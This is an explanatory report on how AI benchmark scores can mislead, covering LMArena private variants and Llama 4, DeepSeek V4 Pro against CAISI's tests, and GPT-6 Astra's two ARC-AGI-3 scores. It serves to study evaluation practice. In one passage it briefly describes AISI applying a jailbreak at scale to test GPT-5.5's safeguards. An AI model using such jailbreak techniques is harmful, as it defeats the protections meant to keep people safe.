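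The evidence does not fully connect the private entries to the customised variant, although the two are often treated as one scandal. The 27 entries had codenames such as "kronus" and "gaia", which do not show which entry became the ranked variant or whether it had the highest score. The 20 points in the example above are therefore not an estimate of what Meta gained. For a company that downloaded Maverick because of its ranking, the hidden entries mattered less than the customisation. The variant in second place was not available to download, so even a perfectly measured ranking would not have applied to the model the company received.

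### LMArena's reply

LMArena objected mainly to the simulation. The first version of the paper showed a gain of about 100 points from private testing, and LMArena replied that this number came from an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation drew scores from bell curves and did not use the Bradley-Terry model. In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues simulate battles, use that model and report a gain of 50 points for 20 variants, although one summary still mentions 100 points for ten.

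LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, assuming identical entries as in the first example above. The exact arithmetic for that case gives about 14 points, and the paper's approximation gives 18, so the two sides hardly disagree about the effect of luck. Nearly all of the remaining gap between 11 and 50 points comes from real differences between variants. LMArena doesn't count these as bias because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In an earlier statement on X, quoted by The Decoder, it said it was "a positive thing" if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

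That defence is fair when the developer releases the variant that won, but Meta had released a different variant of Llama 4 a few weeks earlier. LMArena also argued that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model. This is true only if longer answers with more emoticons count as a substantial improvement. Voters evidently liked them, but a company that wants short answers from a customer-service bot might not.

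The reply covers several other points:

- On the identical copies, LMArena said that their margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not differ meaningfully. This is correct, but it doesn't contradict the researchers, who were showing that a developer can publish the luckier of two meaningless differences.
- On favouritism, it said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere with nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Cohere had entered no private variants before the period of the study, however, and entered some of them for its experiments.
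- On secrecy, it said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised that a future version would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the existing one did not make this clear.
- On open models, it said that they made up 40.9% of the battles, far more than the paper's 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's figure for open-weight models brings the total to almost 39%, so this dispute is mostly about definitions.
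- On training data, it objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that such data helps on similar prompts, but it does not establish how many points a developer would gain on the live leaderboard.
- On sampling, it said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is a reason for the imbalance, which LMArena did not deny.

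### The rules in 2026

After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena promised clearer rules. By September 2025, its policy (LMArena, 2025) explicitly allowed private testing of several variants, limited the leaderboard to publicly available models, and marked scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, keeps these rules and adds conditions for models listed on the leaderboard before their general release. An undated, apparently newer version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows private testing of several variants.

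Arena has adopted some of the researchers' five recommendations, but not the two that would prevent developers from choosing the best of many hidden scores:

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants permanently | Arena gives private results only to the developer, which can withdraw a variant during testing |
| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | Arena sets no number and allows as many as its system can handle |
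| Retire the same share of proprietary and open models | Arena sets no shares |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Arena usually gives public models equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena applies a stricter rule to public models than to private ones. Once it starts testing a public model, it will not stop, and it publishes the score. A developer that expects a poor result therefore has a reason to test privately first.

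The preliminary label is meant to address the luck that remains from private testing. In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to keep a similar label until a model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule is stricter in that it applies after any private test, but Arena now asks only for "enough" new votes, without giving a number.

Arena also doesn't specify whether the old votes still count once the label is removed. Suppose a variant finished its private test with 1,200 votes and a score 20 points too high. After 2,400 new votes, a rating based on all 3,600 would still be about 7 points too high, while one based only on the new votes would not have this error.

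The new conditions for early listing address the Llama 4 problem more directly. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and promise publicly to release it within two weeks of the score. If Arena finds the two differ, it removes the model until it can test the released version. The developer must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

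These conditions would probably have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard as an early entry, but they don't guarantee that a buyer will get the ranked model. A model also qualifies if the public can use it through a chat service. A developer could therefore tune a variant for voters, offer it in its own app, have it ranked under a clear name, and publish different weights for download. Under the April 2026 policy, a developer could also choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), but the newer version no longer mentions that option.

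## DeepSeek V4 Pro on its developer's benchmarks and on a government test suite

Developers can select among benchmarks as well as private variants of a model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026 with results on benchmarks it had selected. The same month, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, tested the model on its own suite. The two sets of results differ on how far V4 Pro trails US models. According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's results make V4 Pro look about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but on CAISI's suite it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

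### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro at its highest reasoning setting with three US models and two Chinese ones. V4 Pro comes first on three of the 22 benchmarks in the main table. It beats Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 benchmarks where both have a score. Many of its losses are tiny, such as 80.6% against 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

DeepSeek therefore published losses as well as wins. Its table even gives V4 Pro's 67.9% on the original version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, rather than the score of about 72% on a verified subset, although another developer had found faults in the benchmark's environment.

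The text of *DeepSeek-V4* also makes a more modest claim than the table, putting the model about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier on reasoning benchmarks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* calls this broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month US lead, while ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) says the gap felt larger than DeepSeek admitted. The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's scores, so the developer and the government disagree by less than the two-month and eight-month figures suggest.

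The table has no cybersecurity benchmark and no test of abstract reasoning like ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which V4 Pro turned out to be weak. There is no evidence that DeepSeek ran such tests and hid the results, but someone who read only the table would not have learned of the weakness.

### How CAISI ran its tests

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out, meaning developers could not train or tune their models on the tasks. One is PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Its tasks require a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is the ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set, which only a few outside parties may have seen.

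| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
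| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Because anyone can download V4 Pro, CAISI could run it on cloud chips under its own control. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, including maximum reasoning. For agent tasks, it used the standard ReAct agent in Inspect, an open-source testing framework. The ReAct agent is a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

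CAISI also limited how much text a model could process. It allowed 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The weights, which appear in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), are

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 400,000 tokens of new material. Because it sends its earlier work back to the model at every step, its total input reaches 10 million tokens. Its weighted total is 100,000 + 92,000 + 200,000, or 392,000, which is within the smaller budget. The formula gives little weight to history the agent rereads but counts long reasoning in full.

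### What the GPQA Diamond check rules out

A low score from an outside tester may only mean that the tester set the model up badly. To rule this out, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. DeepSeek had reported 90.1%, and CAISI got 90%.

This would have exposed a serious mistake, such as running the model with reasoning switched off. The model then scores 72.9% on GPQA Diamond, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, which is 17 points lower. A smaller error, such as using the "high" reasoning setting instead of "max", could have gone unnoticed. It lowers the GPQA Diamond score by one point, well within chance variation, but lowers the score on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 38.3% to 27.4%.

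GPQA Diamond also involves no tools, so reproducing it says little about the agent setup. The two parties did both run one agent benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and there the results differ. V4 Pro scored 80.6% in DeepSeek's table and 74% at CAISI, while Opus 4.6 fell only from 80.8% to 79%. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than those of other testers, probably because of the system prompt, scaffold and token budget. DeepSeek used its own framework and allowed up to 500 steps. Part of V4 Pro's lag in software engineering may therefore come from the conditions of the test. (Both parties were also using a benchmark that OpenAI had abandoned in February because of faulty tasks and leaked answers.)

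The GPQA Diamond result is evidence that DeepSeek reported this one score accurately and that CAISI ran the model properly. The score may not represent the model's general ability, since V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by one point on GPQA Diamond but by 16 points on PortBench.

### From nine benchmarks to one scale

To get from separate scores to a lag in months, CAISI used item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Its version is the same formula that Truong and colleagues used to look for faulty questions:

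p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ. The software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded passes and failures.

Suppose a test has ten easy tasks with a difficulty of −1 and ten hard ones with a difficulty of 2. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance, σ(2), of passing each easy task and a 27% chance, σ(−1), of passing each hard one. On average, it would pass 8.8 easy tasks and 2.7 hard ones, or 11.5 in total. Fitting reverses this calculation, so a model that passes 11 or 12 of the 20 tasks gets an estimated ability of about 1.

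If every task has the same weight, this version of IRT estimates ability from the number of passes alone. A model that passes nine easy tasks and two hard ones gets the same ability estimate as one that passes two easy tasks and nine hard ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a post on the method, points out that the second pattern would be surprising even if the total were ordinary. V4 Pro's results have a milder form of this problem, because a single ability estimate can't show that it beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but trails it badly in cybersecurity.

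CAISI converts abilities to a points scale like Chatbot Arena's, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds are three times as high. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance of solving it and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. Plotting the scores against release dates gives the lag of about eight months.

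The chart behind that figure uses 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The five domains have equal weight, as do the benchmarks within each domain. Outsiders can't recalculate the combined scores from the published percentages. The widest gap between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro in the table, on ARC-AGI-2, only doubles the odds of success, while the combined scores imply that they triple. Both can be right, because two models that pass the same easy tasks and fail the same impossible ones will have similar percentages even if they differ a lot on the tasks in between. Checking this would require each model's result on every task.

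Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue in a NIST report that explicit statistical models make benchmarking more accurate and reliable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, because AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data the method was developed for. CAISI had 35 models, for example, while an exam board may have thousands of students. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of ±28 points, but it calculated that margin on the assumption that the formula is right.

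### Published and independent scores from eight developers

The accuracy of DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score is typical. For each of eight developers, Epoch AI took the best model it had tested on GPQA Diamond and compared the published score with the score from its own test.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
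| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third-party figure that the company had endorsed. For each model, Epoch AI subtracted its own score from the published one and divided the difference by the standard error of Epoch AI's score. A result above 1.96 or below -1.96 would have been significant, but all were between -1 and 1. The published scores were higher in six of the eight cases, and on average across all eight they were only 0.7 points higher.

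The test could miss modest exaggeration. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer would have to inflate its score by 4 to 6 points before the difference counted as significant. The study also covers only one benchmark and one model per developer, none released after 2025.

Still, large inflation of GPQA Diamond scores appears to be rare among leading developers, so a buyer can reasonably worry less about whether such a score is false and more about which scores are missing. Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA Diamond score, for example, passed Epoch AI's test, although Meta had entered a different version of the model on Chatbot Arena.

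### Which objections to CAISI's result succeed

CAISI also had to choose its benchmarks, and the choice affects the result. V4 Pro averages 1.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's five science and mathematics benchmarks, but 4.8 points lower across all nine benchmarks. If each domain counts equally, as in CAISI's method, V4 Pro is 7.7 points behind. The single ARC-AGI-2 benchmark then counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. CAISI does not average percentages, but its weights also lower V4 Pro's combined score relative to that of Opus 4.6.

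The suite also leaves out some abilities that DeepSeek's customers may want. DeepSeek's table covers web research, very long documents and Chinese factual questions. V4 Pro scored 84.4% on the Chinese questions, against 76.4% for Opus 4.6. For a company that needs a Chinese-language assistant, those results are more useful than scores on hacking puzzles. The objection is therefore valid against any claim that V4 Pro lags by eight months on every kind of work.

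It does not show that CAISI picked tests to make V4 Pro look bad. CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance, and it published all nine results, including those on which V4 Pro does well. It had also described five of the nine benchmarks in an earlier report on DeepSeek's models. However, V4 Pro's three largest deficits are on benchmarks newer to the suite, so readers have to take CAISI's word that it committed to those in advance.

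One of CAISI's charts is more open to criticism because it shows the benchmarks DeepSeek selected beside only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags. Someone who saw the chart without the full table would be comparing two selective sets of benchmarks.

The secrecy of the tests is a harder problem, because neither DeepSeek nor anyone else outside CAISI can inspect PortBench for the kind of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. But developers could train on a public test, and V4 Pro also lags on two benchmarks that CAISI did not keep secret: ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an outside foundation, and CTF-Archive, which CAISI now describes as public. This support is weakened by the fact that V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an estimate. CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used IRT to fill in the rest, without reporting how many it ran. The secrecy is a good reason not to rely on PortBench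 alone, but it does not overturn the finding that V4 Pro lags.

The results do not show that DeepSeek trained on public benchmarks either. V4 Pro scores much lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, but GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same two scores, so the gap may only mean that PortBench is harder.

CAISI's cost comparison deserves more doubt than its capability results. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro is more cost-efficient than other models of similar capability, but compared it with only one, GPT-5.4 mini. It had excluded US models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. The price rule can exclude a model that costs more per token but less overall because it needs far fewer tokens. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

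Part of that range may come from how the two companies price repeated input:

| Price per million tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input already in the cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Which model is cheaper depends on the task, even if both use the same number of tokens. A task with 100,000 tokens of new input and 50,000 of output would cost about $0.35 with V4 Pro and $0.30 with GPT-5.4 mini. If an agent also reread 2 million cached tokens, the task would cost about $0.38 with V4 Pro and $0.45 with GPT-5.4 mini.

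CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money spent on failures. It used the developers' prices, but other companies can host V4 Pro and charge different prices. The objection is right, and for a buyer the result is only a comparison with GPT-5.4 mini on these tasks.

### CAISI's position as a US government body

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China in AI. MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025) quotes an official statement about CAISI's earlier DeepSeek report, in which the government declared that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that the same report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably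 has a political agenda. It cites an Artificial Analysis index on which the gap between the two countries has stayed roughly constant, whereas CAISI's chart shows it widening.

This is a good reason to doubt that the gap is widening, but a constant gap could still be eight months long. CAISI also reported results that don't fit a simple story of American dominance, including V4 Pro's lower costs and its strength in mathematics. CAISI's political interest is a reason to check its work, just as a supplier's commercial interest would be.

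Later tests by other parties help only a little, because they cover other models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint test in July by the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top US models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A second government's involvement makes a purely American bias less likely, but the US models are unnamed, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

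By October, the gap looked smaller on some measures. 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was within three points of the best US model on Artificial Analysis's index. DeepSeek ranked second on a cybersecurity evaluation, the field in which CAISI had found V4 Pro far behind. The October results show how quickly a published lag can go out of date, but they can't show that CAISI was wrong in April.

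DeepSeek also commissioned an outside test of a later version, published in November as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, designed and ran the tests. It says that the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. That arrangement was better for readers than METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI to approve the post. DeepSeek still chose and paid the evaluator, so both this kind of test and CAISI's would be useful.

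### The developer's claims beside the tester's results

CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has a format that makes selective reporting easier to notice. For each of four topics, CAISI gives its own assessment and results, followed by the developer's self-reported results:

| Topic | Z.ai's published claim | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capabilities | Coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, and well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench |
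| Cyber capabilities | None | Similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Agent security | None | Probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models |
| Safeguards | None | Answers sensitive biology questions far more often than the US models tested |

A reader of Z.ai's announcement would see only the coding claim. The blank entries show a buyer where Z.ai has provided no evidence. Without them, a buyer worried about misuse would have to notice for itself that Z.ai had published no safeguard results. The blanks don't prove that Z.ai ran other tests and hid the results, and in agent security it would have had a good result to report.

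CAISI could extend this format to overall capabilities, where it quotes Z.ai's general claim but does not list the company's individual scores beside its own. It did reproduce Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics test, before relying on its setup. It also states that it used Z.ai's custom prompt for the mathematics benchmarks and that scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. A buyer who writes a different prompt may see that drop.

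For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards disabled, which reduces refusals. This is the right choice for comparing what the models can do, but it may overstate the advantage that ordinary users of the US models would have on hacking tasks, because the public versions can block some of that work.

The GLM-5.2 results also show how imprecise a lag in months can be. Z.ai released the model in June 2026, and CAISI matched it to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. CAISI had matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, which came out about four months before GPT-5.2. Yet the two Chinese models scored within about 2 points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they share. GLM-5.2 led by 7 points on the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 Pro's score is an estimate. CAISI had also changed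 the suite by July, when its results included a new hacking benchmark and no longer listed ARC-AGI-2. Some of the four-month difference may therefore come from the change of tests rather than from the models.

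## GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

DeepSeek and CAISI tested V4 Pro separately and mostly on different benchmarks, so many things could explain the gap between their results. The case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is simpler. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. One organisation ran both tests on the same private tasks, and the main difference was how much of its own earlier work the model could remember.

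### How the games work

Each ARC-AGI-3 task is a small video game without instructions. The system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, presses a key or clicks on a cell, and sees what changes. It has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then complete increasingly difficult levels.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for a completed level as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

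where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 25 scores 64% and one that takes 40 scores 25%. Only actions in the game count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between moves.

Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, a system that finishes three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Astra's 62.7% is therefore not the share of games it solved.

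ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, so a system can score well below 100% and still do better than a typical person.

### What the model could remember

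Before each move, Astra reasons in private text that the user doesn't see. With the Standard harness, it has only the notes it chose to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. Both features belong to OpenAI's programming interface. (ARC Prize calls each setup a harness, but the games and the grading are the same, so only the scaffold differs.)

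In July, OpenAI had shown why this matters, using its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose Sol infers on move 12 that a key rotates a block only when the block touches a wall. If its reply contains only the next move, the explanation is lost, and Sol has to infer the rule again on move 13.

The official harness at that time also discarded the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 frames. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game. A model that took as many would lose its first observations before it finished the level.

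With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI's figures combine the two settings, so they don't show how much each contributed.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest $1,000):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
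|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, their scores differ by 36 points at max and 45 points at high. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best Standard result. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting.

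With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning off as with reasoning on low. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. The instructions in *ARC-AGI-3* tell the model that its entire reply will be carried to the next turn. With reasoning off, a model may do its thinking in the reply, which the harness keeps. On the low setting, it does some of its thinking privately, and that part is lost.

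### What OpenAI and ARC Prize concluded

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A footnote says that OpenAI's own harness "changes two settings to better match real-world performance" and that the changes don't specifically target the benchmark. The results table leaves out Astra's other score, 62.7%. It puts the 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from ARC Prize's standard setup.

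The comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% spread widely. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it had repeated the comparison without the caveat, and says the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

OpenAI also reports each model's best score across reasoning settings. According to TNW, a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's adapter result at the max setting. The published 99.9% is the result at the high setting. Choosing the best of six settings added little because all six adapter scores were close to 100%.

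ARC Prize agrees with much of OpenAI's claim. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at max effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which ARC Prize calls a major milestone. But ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. "Saturates" is accurate for the Provider Adapter, where almost no room for improvement remains, but not for the Standard harness, where Astra was 37 points short.

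By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores between 97.46% and 100% for four newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Scores this close to the maximum can't show which of the leading models is better.

### Which claim each score supports

OpenAI had published a useful way to think about the two scores three months before the launch. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim, each of which needs a different setup:

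| Claim | Setup that OpenAI recommends | Relevant ARC-AGI-3 result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: a system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Astra's 99.9% |
| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds | Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% |
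| Safeguard robustness: protections withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for the type of attacker in question | None |

The 99.9% score is evidence that Astra can learn and finish these games efficiently when it uses features available to any customer of OpenAI's interface. It doesn't show that Astra is 92 points better than Sol, because nobody tested Sol with the same features on the same private games.

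It also doesn't show that Opus 5 couldn't achieve a similar result. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own tests, because outside teams normally have access only to the public games, and ARC Prize has released software that scores 100% on those by replaying human solutions.

The 62.7% score supports the claim that Astra is much better than Sol under the same minimal conditions, but it doesn't measure the most Astra can do. The comparison with Opus 5 is less certain because, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains, ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. If so, Astra's lead over Opus 5 would be larger in a fairer test. Sol's low ranking is more doubtful than Astra's lead.

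Sol's 38.3% doesn't settle that question either, although The Decoder's headline compares it with Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI measured the 38.3% on the public games, while official scores come from the private ones. Under the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the private ones (7.8%).

OpenAI's playbook says evaluators should label a comparison as system-to-system or strong-elicitation when the systems run under different optimised setups. OpenAI's launch table has no such label, even though only Astra's score in the ARC-AGI-3 row used an optimised setup. The footnote disclosed how OpenAI ran Astra, but readers also needed to know that the neighbouring scores came from a different harness.

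Neither score is evidence about safeguards. To test safeguards, the scaffold has to represent what an attacker could build. When the UK's AISI tested GPT-5.5, for example, its experts used OpenAI's Codex to build software that applied one successful jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) to a whole set of malicious requests.

### How budget and hardware change scores

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. OpenAI's playbook reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on these ranges by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. One range would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

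The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. For the best models on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the 80% time horizon rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models benefit more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

How much a larger budget helps depends on the benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models a simple shared scaffold and larger budgets than testers normally allow:

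| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

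AISI's summary of this research reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. That gain is measured from a baseline of 1 million tokens. Testers usually allow far more on these benchmarks, so ordinary scores already include most of the gain. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

Some of the gains also depend on checking answers against an answer key, which users with a new question usually don't have. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and counted a run as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the models learned after each answer whether it was right, but only 9.3 points when they didn't.

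Even the computer's memory limit can change a score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same scaffold and six resource limits. The strictest setup shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources. Removing the limits reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks and raised the success rate by 6 points.

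Those 6 points came mostly from tasks the model could not have solved under tight limits. Tripling the allowance prevented many crashes but made no clear difference to the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing large software packages, which exhausts a small memory allowance before they have written any code. Others do the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory, so the limit can change which model scores higher.

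On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, scores rose by only 1.54 points with five times the memory. Anthropic suggests doubting any lead under 3 points on such benchmarks unless the setups are documented and match.

The differences among Astra's six adapter scores are small enough that they could be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score could vary by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run a tester reported. ARC Prize's testing policy uses a single run for each score. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is far too large to be due to chance.

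### Shared or tailored scaffolds

OpenAI objects mainly that a common scaffold can hide abilities a model would show in ordinary use. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning available in ChatGPT and Codex. A scaffold that removes it tests the models under conditions most OpenAI customers never encounter.

A common scaffold may not be neutral between models either. The Standard harness favours models that write good notes in their visible replies over models that do most of their thinking in private. OpenAI suggests its Codex command-line tool as a shared scaffold for coding tests, but a competitor could reasonably object that OpenAI develops Codex alongside its own models.

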